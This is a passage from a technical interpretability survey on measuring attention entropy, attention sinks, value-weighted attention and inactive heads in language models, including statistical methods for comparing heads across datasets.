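As the sink mass approaches 1, *H*_rest describes a smaller share of the head's attention. With a sink mass of 0.99 and 100 other keys, spreading the remaining weight evenly over those keys instead of putting it all on one raises *H*_rest by 4.6 nats but the total entropy by only 0.046. Rounding can also make *H*_rest undefined. If 1,000 keys share 0.00001 of the weight equally, each gets 0.00000001, which float16 rounds to zero.

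There is no accepted cutoff. Vig and Belinkov's 90% limit for GPT-2 is a reasonable starting point, and repeating the analysis at 95% and 99% shows how much the result depends on the cutoff. It helps to report the share of rows removed alongside the result, because it may differ between datasets. If a head lost 20% of its rows on one dataset and 95% on another, the second score would describe only the few rows in which the head attended less to its sink.

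A cutoff based on weights can still discard rows that matter. When the sink mass is 0.95, the other tokens have 5% of the weight. But if their vectors are 100 times as long as the sink's, they contribute 84% of the total after each weight is multiplied by its vector's length.

### Value-weighted attention

Kobayashi and colleagues' method takes these lengths into account. They rewrite the head's output at position *i* as a sum of one vector per key:

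$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here *x*_j is the vector that the head reads at position *j*. The matrix *W*^V and the bias *b*^V turn it into a value, and *W*^O is the head's output matrix. The contribution of key *j*, its weight times its vector length, is the length of one term in this sum. To compute a concentration score from these contributions, one can rescale them to sum to one:

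$$w_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\sum_{l} \alpha_{il}\,\lVert f(x_l)\rVert}$$

In the example with 101 keys, if the first token's vector is a tenth as long as the others, the token's share falls from 0.90 to 0.47 and the concentration score from 0.83 to 0.32. If the vector is a hundredth as long, the share is 0.08 and the score is 0.02. This method doesn't require labeling the sink in advance or choosing a cutoff, which is convenient when the sink's position varies.

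For tokens other than sinks, value-weighting usually changes less. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the vector lengths within a BERT head was, on average, 22% of their mean. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, much weaker than for [SEP]. In a test on German-to-English translation, value-weighted attention matched human-marked word pairs more accurately than the weights alone, so value-weighting seems to do more than discount sinks.

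Barbero and colleagues later applied the same idea to a larger model, Gemma 7B. They examined a first-layer head that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head's attention is concentrated in both cases, but its output is much larger when the previous token is an apostrophe.

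Rescaling the contributions hides that difference because it removes their overall size. If a head's vectors all become ten times shorter, its value-weighted score stays the same. The contributions can also cancel out, as when two equally weighted vectors of the same length point in opposite directions and add up to zero. Reports of value-weighted entropy should therefore include the length of the head's output vector.

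### Testing for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested which of these quantities best identifies heads that a model can do without. They began with six scores.

| Quantity | The head may be inactive if it is |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention rows | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
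| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output | Low |

Dividing each of the six scores by its average over the heads in the same layer gives six more, for a total of 12. The scores select quite different heads. With thresholds that selected about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores that overlapped most had in common only 58% of the heads that either selected. For every other score except the layer-normalised version of first-token weight, fewer than 19% of the selected heads were also among those with the highest first-token weight.

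To test whether these heads were really inactive, the researchers removed them. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice exam questions in the MMLU benchmark. For each question, they computed a score for every head, set the outputs of heads with scores beyond a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. The removed heads could therefore differ between questions. They tried seven thresholds for each type of score, chosen to remove up to about 30% of heads, and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

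They repeated the test on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the average share of removable heads across the 14 models.

| Benchmark | Chosen by first-token weight | Chosen by the best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

This is the basis for the paper's finding that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average. The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, since the last column uses whichever of the 11 did best for each model on the same questions. For a fairer comparison that uses one score throughout, the paper reports the average output length, divided by the layer average, for three models on MMLU. With this score, 8.60% of heads were removable, against 2.64% with first-token weight. The advantage is still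 large, and this score was the best of the 12 for 8 of the 14 models. Measuring the output after the output matrix, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, gave a similar share of removable heads, 8.29%.

First-token weight was the best measure for finding removable heads in three models on MMLU, including Qwen2.5-14B, but it did very badly for OLMo-2. In one OLMo-2 model, 2.14% of heads were removable according to first-token weight, compared with 20.60% according to output length. Average entropy, the measure closest to a concentration score, wasn't the best for any model on any of the three benchmarks.

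Scores based on attention weights can miss an inactive head. The head may use a sink other than the first token, or divide its weight among several tokens with short value vectors. Its attention may even be broad, if all the value vectors are short. These scores can also mislabel a head that matters as inactive, because heavy attention to the first token doesn't guarantee a negligible output.

First-token weight also depends more on the dataset than output length relative to the layer does. To select 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model by first-token weight, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The corresponding thresholds for relative output length were 0.457, 0.473 and 0.435. Heads selected by first-token weight made up over 60% of layer 23 on MMLU, but on PIQA they were common in the early layers. Prompt length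 probably explains part of these differences, since the MMLU prompts contained five worked examples and ran to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts contained no examples. The MMLU threshold of 0.077 is also so low that many of the selected heads may not have had a real sink on the first token.

The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions that a model answers in a single pass, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that removing the wrong head could do more damage when a model generates long text. Accuracy can also stay the same while other behaviour changes. A head that is inactive on these questions may be needed on other data, like the Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code.

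## How a head's attention changes with domain, prompt and difficulty

Some attention heads behave very differently on different kinds of text, yet ranking a model's heads by how much each writes gives nearly the same order from one document to the next. These findings are compatible because individual heads can change without much effect on the ranking, and because how much a head writes is a different property from how concentrated its attention is.

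### A head that is active on code

Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, counting both from zero, is dormant on Wikipedia but active on code. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* compares its attention on Wikipedia and GitHub samples from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The head has a sink on the first token in the Wikipedia samples but not in the GitHub samples. To test whether this difference matters, the paper sets the head's value vectors to zero, so that the head writes nothing, and measures the model's loss again. The loss gets clearly worse on GitHub text and hardly changes on Wikipedia.

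The paper uses this head as its example because it is easy to describe when the head is active. It reports that many other heads also change with context, often for less obvious reasons. The example therefore shows that a head's activity can change between domains, but not how many heads behave this way.

Such a head can seem less selective when it attends more to ordinary tokens. Suppose that on prose its sink mass is 0.95 and the remaining weights, once renormalized, have an entropy of 3 nats. The entropy of the full row is then 0.35 nats. Suppose that on code the sink mass falls to 0.2 and the remaining entropy to 1 nat. Attention among the ordinary tokens is now more concentrated, but the entropy of the full row rises to 1.30 nats.

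Heads can also gain or lose a sink between domains without changing the model's sink rate, which Gu and colleagues found to be similar across domains. If 50 heads had a sink only on prose and another 50 only on code, the two rates would be equal.

### Why a head goes dormant

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reproduces this behaviour in a transformer with one layer and one head, trained on artificial sequences of characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

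The feedforward network can learn the usual rule by itself because the rule depends only on the current character, but copying requires the head. After training, the head attends to the previous character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Removing the head makes copying worse than random guessing but leaves the usual predictions intact. Removing the feedforward network makes the usual predictions almost random, while copying stays much better than chance.

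From this the paper derives a condition for dormancy. A head will develop a sink if the model can predict the next token without it and if reading from any ordinary token would make the prediction worse. Training then pushes its weight towards a token that does little harm. In a simplified version of the model, the start token has a score of *a* and the other *M* tokens have a score of 0, so the weight left for those tokens is

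$$1 - m = \frac{M}{e^{a} + M}$$

The paper proves that *a* grows like half the logarithm of the training time if the start token's value vector stays fixed with all its entries equal. The exponential of *a* therefore grows like the square root of the training time, so once the sink is strong, training four times as long roughly halves the weight on the other tokens.

In this toy model, the head concentrates on one token whether it is active or dormant. A dataset with more triggers would make the head more useful without necessarily changing its attention entropy.

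Heads in large models might switch targets by ranking them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, ask how often heads attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. A head can do this just by giving the first kind a higher score. Suppose a query sees 100 keys, the first token always scores 7, a matching token would score 10, and the others score 0. Without a match, the first token gets 92% of the weight and the entropy is 0.67 nats. With a match, the matching token gets 95% and the entropy is 0.24 nats. The head now attends mostly to a different token, but the effective number of keys only falls from 1.9 to 1.3.

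### Prompts with and without a repeated name

A head's concentration can also change between prompts of the same length and almost the same form. The best-known test case is a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Alice". Earlier research traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

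The blog experiment in which susceptibility unexpectedly changed used this circuit and counted 23 of the model's 144 heads as part of it. It measured each head's divergence from uniform attention on 50 prompts that repeated a name and 50 that didn't, such as "After Mary and John sat down for dinner, Sarah gave a gift to". All the prompts were 15 tokens long, so length can't explain a difference between the two sets, and any rise in divergence equals the fall in entropy.

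The results depended on the heads' roles. Name movers and the heads that suppress the repeated name shifted clearly between the two kinds of prompt. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, was more concentrated when a name was repeated. The circuit's previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads and induction heads showed no shift. (An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it.)

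It is surprising that concentration didn't shift in the duplicate-token heads, because these heads attend to an earlier copy of a name and the second kind of prompt doesn't contain one. They may attend to the first token instead, with equally concentrated attention. The experiment measured only concentration, so it would not detect a change in which token the heads attend to.

The shift in the name movers also has more than one possible explanation. Alice is the only sensible answer to the first prompt, but either Mary or John would fit the second. A name mover that split its attention equally between two names would have 0.69 nats more entropy than if it attended only to one, even if its function were the same in both cases. Such an increase would reflect the prompt's ambiguity and wouldn't show that the head had become inactive.

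Across all 144 heads, the shifts were larger inside the circuit than outside it (*p* = 0.0002), though some heads outside it also shifted. The test treats the heads as independent, but they all belong to one model and were measured on the same prompts. Heads in later layers may also be more selective in general, and the analysis doesn't compare circuit heads with other heads at the same depth.

For each pair of heads, the experiment also measured the correlation between the two heads' concentrations over the 50 prompts of each kind. One head in layer 8, outside the known circuit, had a very different correlation with a name mover when a name was repeated. This head could be an undiscovered part of the circuit, but some large differences are expected among more than 10,000 pairs, and no ablation has tested the head. These results come from one blog experiment on one circuit, so they are better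 evidence that concentration can depend on the prompt than that concentration identifies the heads a task needs.

### One head with several behaviours

A narrow set of prompts can also give a misleading picture of a head's function. Earlier work had described one early-layer head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 as part of a mechanism for tracking line width, in which the head attends from each newline to a previous one. Luger and colleagues examined the model's heads on a broad sample of text. On this sample, the line-width head also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokeniser splits the year 1776, and between the parts of a split word, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

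Luger and colleagues then compared the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. All three sets of vectors formed separate clusters for years, split words and newlines. The researchers are fairly confident that these behaviours are unrelated and account for most of what the head does.

The average score of such a head depends on how often each behaviour occurs in the dataset. If the head attends sharply in all three cases, a history book with many years and a poem with many newlines would give similar entropies. But the mean attention distance would be much greater for the poem, because consecutive newlines are a whole line apart, while the two parts of a year are adjacent.

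When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head they studied attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. A set of historical texts about the 1970s could therefore produce different scores from a set about the 1990s, although a person would say both contain the same kind of token.

A head with varied uses may still have only one behaviour. Another head in the same model helps answer multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were of this kind. It was also active on other texts, including dialogues and sentiment classification, and its vectors formed one continuous cloud. In each case the head seemed to copy content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

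A third head's attention depended heavily on a single country name. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the query at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put a weight of 0.87 on an apparently irrelevant "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced that weight to 0.08. When the replacement was one of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

This happens because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But the pattern was less clear on ordinary text, and they think they have found only part of what the head does.

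The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 in attention to one key isn't enough to determine how concentration changed. The Rényi-2 effective number is at most 1.3 when that key receives 0.87 of the attention, but when it receives 0.08, the other 0.92 could be on a single token or spread over hundreds.

### Do harder problems broaden attention?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that attention is broader on harder problems. The problems come from four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They rated a problem as harder when fewer of 14 language models answered it correctly. For six of the models, they computed the entropy of every head's attention on 200 problems and averaged it over heads and layers.

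Entropy tended to be higher on harder problems, which fewer models answered correctly. The correlation between entropy and the number of correct models was moderate and consistent across the six models, ranging from −0.41 to −0.48. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 17% to 23% of the variation in entropy.

Prompt length could produce the same result. Usama and Chang describe using raw entropy, whose maximum rises with prompt length, and mention no adjustment for the number of tokens. If the harder problems are longer, average entropy could rise even if the heads don't respond to difficulty. Comparisons between benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, face a similar problem.

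A partial correlation shows how strong the effect of length would have to be. Let *H* be the entropy, *c* the number of models that answer correctly and *L* the logarithm of the prompt length. The correlation between entropy and difficulty that remains after removing the linear effect of length is

$$r_{Hc \cdot L} = \frac{r_{Hc} - r_{HL}\, r_{cL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HL}^2)(1 - r_{cL}^2)}}$$

The six correlations between entropy and the number of correct models average −0.43. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.8 with entropy and −0.5 with the number of correct models. The partial correlation, controlling for length, would then be −0.06, so length would explain almost all of the relationship. If length's correlation with the number of correct models were −0.2, the partial correlation would be −0.46, and length would explain none of it. These length correlations are hypothetical, but anyone with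 the prompts could compute the real ones.

Differences between the benchmarks could also cause the correlation. If one benchmark has harder problems and a format that leads to broad attention, difficulty will correlate with entropy in the pooled data even if the two are unrelated within each benchmark. Computing the correlation separately for each benchmark would show whether this is the case.

Usama and Chang studied entropy to explain why models represent hard problems more similarly than easy ones. Average similarity was 0.897 for hard problems and 0.830 for easy ones, where 1 is the maximum. They suggest that broad attention averages over the whole input in much the same way in every model, which makes the representations alike. On the mathematics problems, however, the pattern reversed, and similarity was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They attribute this to the small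 number of correct methods in arithmetic, which would make successful models work alike. They present this explanation as post hoc and describe the entropy analysis as correlational.

Even if difficulty does affect attention entropy, an average over heads and layers can't show which heads are responsible. The average would rise by 0.1 nats if every head's attention became slightly broader, or if entropy rose by 1 nat in a tenth of the heads and stayed the same in the others. It would also rise if the problem required some heads to be active and they moved weight away from their attention sinks.

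### What stays the same across documents

The largest study of stability, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026), measures how a model's total output is divided among its heads. It examines 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. To compare heads, it uses at most 2,048 tokens from each of 170 documents, ten from each of 17 domains of the Pile, a large text collection.

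They start from the same contributions as Kobayashi and colleagues, each attention weight times the length of the vector that the head writes from that key. For a text of *T* tokens, the total for head *h* and its share of the model's total are

$$W_h = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad p_h = \frac{W_h}{\sum_{g} W_g}$$

The share that Maiorca and colleagues measure reflects a head's overall size, not how concentrated its attention is. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a single key, another spreads its weight evenly over 100 keys, and all the vectors have length 2. Both heads have a total of 2 and therefore the same share, but their entropies are 0 and 4.61 nats. Value-weighted entropy discards overall size, so a head's share could stay constant while its concentration changed, or the other way round.

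Maiorca and colleagues compared the shares using rank correlations.

| Comparison | What they ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the documents, same model | Ten depth bins | 0.992 |
| One document and the average of the other 169, same model | Individual heads | 0.953 |
| Two models with different architectures | Ten depth bins | 0.373 |
| Two models with their heads shuffled | Ten depth bins | 0.000 |

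The figure of 0.99 is easy to overinterpret because it doesn't compare individual heads. Maiorca and colleagues averaged the heads within each tenth of the model's depth, which leaves ten numbers per model. If two heads in the same tenth exchanged shares, none of these numbers would change. The numbers for each half of the documents are also averaged over many texts. Unless the split separates the domains, both halves contain a similar mixture, so differences between code and prose largely cancel.

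The second row of the table is a harder test because it ranks every head and compares a single document with the average of the rest. The correlation is still very high, at 0.953, but it relies on an approximation because the stored data contained one average value-vector length per layer instead of one per head. Differences between heads in the same layer can therefore reflect where the heads attend, but not the sizes of their own value vectors. Using the length of each head's actual output, which doesn't require this approximation, the correlation was 0.934.

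How many heads could switch without lowering the correlation further? If each of *N* heads moves by *d* places in the ranking, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models in the study, has 336 heads. If the first and last heads in the ranking swapped places, the correlation would fall only from 1 to 0.964. If ten heads each moved halfway through the ranking and the others stayed fixed, it would still be 0.955. Many small changes could produce the same value, so the correlation alone can't distinguish a few large moves from many small ones. An average over documents could also hide lower correlations for an unusual type of text.

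Maiorca and colleagues also summed attention over all the heads in 850 documents to see which tokens received it. On the same document, each model's ranking of text positions by attention received had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 models. When the consensus came from a different document, the correlation was 0.02. The text therefore largely determines which tokens receive a model's combined attention, even though the model determines how much of the output comes from each head.

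### Can head types be fixed in advance?

This question matters in practice because a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which take up a lot of memory when the text is long. Software can delete some of them, but it needs a budget for how many each head keeps. It can set these budgets once for each model if the number each head requires is stable across texts, but otherwise it has to recompute them as the text changes.

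Xu and colleagues argue for recomputing head types for each input, because the same head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can be "rigid" on one input and "dynamic" on another. But their cutoff is 0.00001 nats, so a head changes type if its maximum entropy rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 nats, even though it puts almost all its attention weight on one key in both cases. Their ablations turn whole stages of the method on or off, so they don't show whether the method would do worse with head types fixed in advance.

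Maiorca and colleagues set each head's budget once, using 200 documents from pretraining text. They had each model repeat a document and scored each stored key by the largest value-weighted attention it received from any query during the repetition, adjusted for the size of the head's input. They kept the highest-scoring keys across the whole model and calculated the fraction of each head's keys that remained. The average of this fraction across documents determined the head's budget.

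This method was compared with KVzip, which processes every new document a second time to choose its budgets and keys. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on RULER, a benchmark with 13 long-text tasks. Without any deletion, the model scored 95.7.

| Reduction in stored keys and values | Budgets fixed in advance | Recomputed for each document |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 95.1 | 95.3 |
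| 8 times | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| 16 times | 66.3 | 74.2 |

Fixed budgets do almost as well as recomputed ones until the reduction becomes extreme. At a 16-fold reduction, recomputing is better for this model, but for Qwen3-8B fixed budgets scored 73.3 and recomputed ones 59.4. KVzip also uses a different method to choose which keys each head keeps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budgets. Still, fixed budgets probably couldn't do so well if most heads needed substantially different budgets for different texts.

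These budgets come closer to measuring breadth than the output shares do, but they describe attention received over a whole document. A head that always attends to the previous token might need to keep nearly every key, even though each of its rows has an entropy of zero. Budgets can therefore stay stable while the entropy of individual rows changes greatly.

The choice of queries also matters. When Maiorca and colleagues set the budgets using attention from the first reading instead of the repetition, they consistently got worse results than with a simpler method that adapts to each document. They point out that a profile can be stable across documents and still be wrong for the purpose.

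### How stable rankings allow large changes

None of these studies reports the entropy of every head on several corpora with texts of equal length. Xu and colleagues come closest. They map each head's maximum entropy on different inputs, but they calculate it from a compressed attention matrix and don't count how many heads switched. Gupta and colleagues found the same normalised entropy on two datasets, but this result covers one head in TabPFN, a model for tables.

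Even if researchers found that the ranking of heads by entropy was very stable, individual heads could still change substantially. Suppose the entropy of head *h* on dataset *D* is

$$\bar{H}(h, D) = \mu + a_h + b_D + e_{hD}$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *a* is the head's usual difference from it, *b* is a shift that affects all heads equally on that dataset, and *e* is the part specific to this head on this dataset. If *a* and *e* vary independently, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_e, the expected correlation between two datasets over all heads is about

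$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If σ_a is 1.2 nats and σ_e is 0.3, the correlation is 0.94. But the difference between a head's scores on the two datasets, apart from any shared shift, has a standard deviation of 0.42 nats. If these differences are normally distributed, about 50 heads in a model with 1,024 would differ by more than 0.83 nats. In practice, most heads may barely change while a few, like the Llama head that is active on code, change a lot.

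The correlation doesn't reflect the shared shift *b*. If every head had 0.5 nats more entropy on one dataset than on the other, and nothing else differed, the correlation would still be 1. Because heads can shift together, a head's average on a broad corpus is a useful baseline only if one also checks how far the other heads' entropies have shifted from their own averages.

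## Comparing the same heads on two datasets

If a head has higher entropy on code than on prose, the cause may be longer inputs, less attention to the first token, an unlucky sample of documents, or a real change in what the head attends to. The following procedure separates these explanations and needs only one run of the model over each dataset.

1. Begin every input with the start token the model had in training, and use the same prompt template in both datasets or none at all. An instruction such as "Continue this text" adds keys that can attract attention themselves.
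2. Match lengths by taking rows from the same range of positions, such as 201 to 250.
3. Choose the queries before looking at any scores. They can be all the tokens in that range, or only a kind of token that both datasets contain, such as line breaks.
4. For every head and document, average three quantities over the rows: the sink mass *m*, the entropy *h*(*m*) of the choice between the sink and everything else, and the remaining entropy multiplied by 1 − *m*.
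5. Average each quantity over the documents in a dataset. Dividing the average of (1 − *m*)*H*_rest by the average of 1 − *m* gives the dataset's remaining entropy, *R*.
6. Subtract one dataset's values from the other's, separately for each head.

Which queries to choose depends on the research question. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) studies how models find facts in long texts. It uses only the positions from which the model predicts the first three tokens of the answer, because the model has little of the answer at that point and must rely more on retrieval.

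The difference in total entropy splits exactly into a part due to the sink and a part due to the other keys:

$$\Delta H = \underbrace{\Delta h - R_{\text{mid}}\,\Delta m}_{\text{sink}} + \underbrace{(1 - m_{\text{mid}})\,\Delta R}_{\text{other keys}}$$

Here Δ is the value on code minus the value on prose, "mid" marks the midpoint of the two values, and *h* and *m* are dataset averages.

### An invented example

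Suppose a head gives the first token 0.6 of its attention on prose and 0.1 on code. In both cases it spreads the rest evenly over 8 other keys.

| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight on each of the 8 other keys | 0.05 | 0.1125 |
| Entropy of the choice between sink and rest (nats) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Remaining entropy (nats) | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 1.50 | 2.20 |

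The total entropy is 0.69 nats higher on code, but the remaining entropy is log 8 on both datasets, so the whole difference comes from the attention on the sink. The head is just as selective among ordinary tokens on code, but it gives them more attention in total. If their vectors are the same on both datasets and the first token adds nothing to the output, the head's output is 2.25 times as long on code.

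Another head could have the same totals for a different reason. If its sink mass were 0.6 on both datasets and it spread the rest over 8 keys on prose and 45 on code, its entropy would also rise by 0.69 nats.

### Intervals and multiple tests

Rows from one document tend to be similar, so 10,000 rows contain less information than 10,000 independent measurements. If each document supplies *k* rows and the correlation between rows of the same document is *r*, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent rows by a factor of

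$$1 + (k - 1)\,r$$

With 200 documents, 50 rows from each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 10,000 rows carry about as much information as 1,700 independent rows, so an interval computed as if all the rows were independent is too narrow by a factor of 2.4.

Resampling whole documents avoids the problem. The researcher draws 200 documents at random from the 200 prose documents, allowing repeats, does the same for code, and recomputes the difference for every head. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each head's differences gives an approximate 95% interval for that head. If several files come from one software project, resampling whole projects is better, since those files are also similar to each other.

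With 1,024 heads, about 51 would have 95% intervals that exclude zero even if none had really changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each head needs a *p*-value below about 0.00005. This is strict, and estimating such small probabilities by resampling takes very many repetitions. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05*k*/1,024, and reports the heads with the *k* smallest *p*-values. If its assumptions about how the tests depend on each other hold, at most 5% of the reported heads are false findings on average.

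The size of a head's shift should be reported along with its *p*-value, because a shift can pass a correction for multiple comparisons without being important. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested whether the 144 heads of GPT-2 small behave unusually at the names of months. When they compared averages for each kind of token, three heads passed a Bonferroni threshold. They then examined individual occurrences of month names for one of these heads and found a difference of only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 2 (*p* = 0.75).

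### Comparing two halves of one dataset

The gap between prose and code should also be larger than the gap between two random halves of the prose. All the samples should contain the same number of documents, because smaller samples give noisier differences. The split should be by document, so that parts of the same text don't end up in both halves.

Adler and colleagues split the documents into two halves by taking alternate ones, then ranked GPT-2's heads on each half using a score described below. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.999 and shared 18 of their top 20 heads. Sampling noise therefore had little effect on that ranking, but it may have more effect on entropy or in a smaller sample.

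Comparing random halves of a dataset measures only sampling noise. If the prose dataset consists of news and novels, comparing those two is a harder test for a gap between prose and code. Suppose a head's attention entropy differs by 0.69 nats between prose and code, but by 0.6 nats between news and novels. The gap between prose and code may be statistically solid, but describing the head as one that responds to code would be misleading, because its entropy differs almost as much between two kinds of prose.

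### Rankings, average shifts and thresholds

A rank correlation shows whether the same heads are the most concentrated on both datasets, and the average shift in concentration shows whether attention generally became broader or narrower. One measure can show a large change between datasets while the other shows none, as in an example with four invented heads.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Rank correlation with prose | Average shift |
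|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on prose | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | | |
| Entropy on code | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Entropy on poetry | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Every head attends more broadly on code than on prose, but the ranking of heads is the same. Poetry reverses the ranking without changing the average. A comparison should report the average for each dataset and the rank correlation between datasets, along with the rank correlation between two halves of one dataset. If the halves correlate at only 0.95, a correlation of 0.94 between prose and code is hardly evidence that the ranking changed.

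A fixed threshold can also fail when every head's entropy shifts by the same amount. Suppose a model's 1,024 heads have normally distributed entropies on prose, with a mean of 2.5 nats and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 nat classes about 68 heads as concentrated. If every head's entropy is 0.5 nats higher on code, the same threshold selects only about 23, although the ranking is unchanged. Choosing the 68 heads with the lowest entropy on each dataset avoids this, but it would select 68 heads even if none were concentrated. Thresholds for first-token attention have the same weakness, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed such different thresholds on different benchmarks.

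Counting the heads above a threshold also doesn't show how much each head's score changed. Tokui and colleagues count a head as a retrieval head if its retrieval score is at least 0.1. In their models with the narrowest heads, the average count rose from 4 to 7 after further training on long texts, but the new heads could have started at 0.09 or near zero. Comparing counts between two datasets, rather than between stages of training, would have the same problem.

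### A baseline for the tokens in a text

Matching the lengths and treating the sink separately still leaves different tokens in the two datasets. A head that attends to names has fewer of them to attend to in code, so its entropy may change even though it still favors the same kinds of token. The "context-conditional mean field" of Adler and colleagues estimates how a head usually divides its attention given the tokens in its context.

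They group tokens by type, meaning the entry in the model's vocabulary, so all occurrences of "the" have the same type. For each head, they first compute the "corpus mean field" *P*_st, the average total attention that a query of type *s* gives to keys of type *t* over all texts. A common type receives a lot of attention partly because it occurs so often. To remove this effect, they divide by the average number of visible keys of that type:

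$$W_{st} = \frac{P_{st}}{\bar{n}_{st}}$$

In a particular text with *n*_t visible copies of type *t*, the predicted attention to that type is

$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{n_t\, W_{st}}{\sum_{u} n_u\, W_{su}}$$

where the sum runs over the types in the text. For an invented example, take a query type for which *W* is 0.5 for the start token, 0.2 for "Mary" and 0.02 for "the". If "Mary" occurs once and "the" five times, the predicted shares are 0.625 for the start token, 0.25 for "Mary" and 0.125 for all the copies of "the" together. Without "Mary", the shares are 0.83 for the start token and 0.17 for "the". The entropy over individual keys falls from 1.10 to 0.72 nats, although the head's preferences are exactly the same.

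For GPT-2, Adler and colleagues estimated these averages from about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They tracked the 1,000 most common types, which cover 66% of the positions, and combined all other types into one entry. They gave the first token its own entry because it receives 40% of all attention. They also dropped pairs of types that occurred together fewer than 20 times. These were 53% of the pairs but received only 3% of the attention.

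The mean-field prediction ignores word order and averages over many rows, so its entropy is usually higher than the entropy of the head's real rows. For example, a previous-token head puts all its weight on one key, but the prediction spreads that weight over every type in the text. Subtracting the predicted entropy from the measured entropy would therefore be a poor test of whether a head has changed.

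### Measuring deviation from the mean field

Adler and colleagues compare what the head writes instead. Let μ_t be the average vector that the head writes from keys of type *t* across the corpus, and *z* its actual output at a query. The predicted output and the deviation are

$$\hat{z} = \sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\,\mu_t, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})$$

The deviation is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It can be high for two reasons, which the difference between the vectors separates:

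$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_t (A_{st} - \hat{A}_{st})\,\bar{v}_t + \sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\,(\bar{v}_t - \mu_t)$$

Here *A*_st is the actual attention to type *t*, and *v̄*_t is the attention-weighted average of the vectors written from keys of that type in this text. The first sum is large if the head attends to unusual tokens. The second is large if the head attends to ordinary tokens that carry unusual content, which entropy can't detect.

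Deviation can also stay the same when entropy changes. In the prose and code example, suppose the first token adds nothing to the head's output and the 8 other keys have the same types and vectors on both datasets. The output vector is then longer on code but points in the same direction. Deviation from one fixed prediction is therefore equal on both datasets, even though total entropy differs by 0.69 nats.

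### What deviation found about in-context learning

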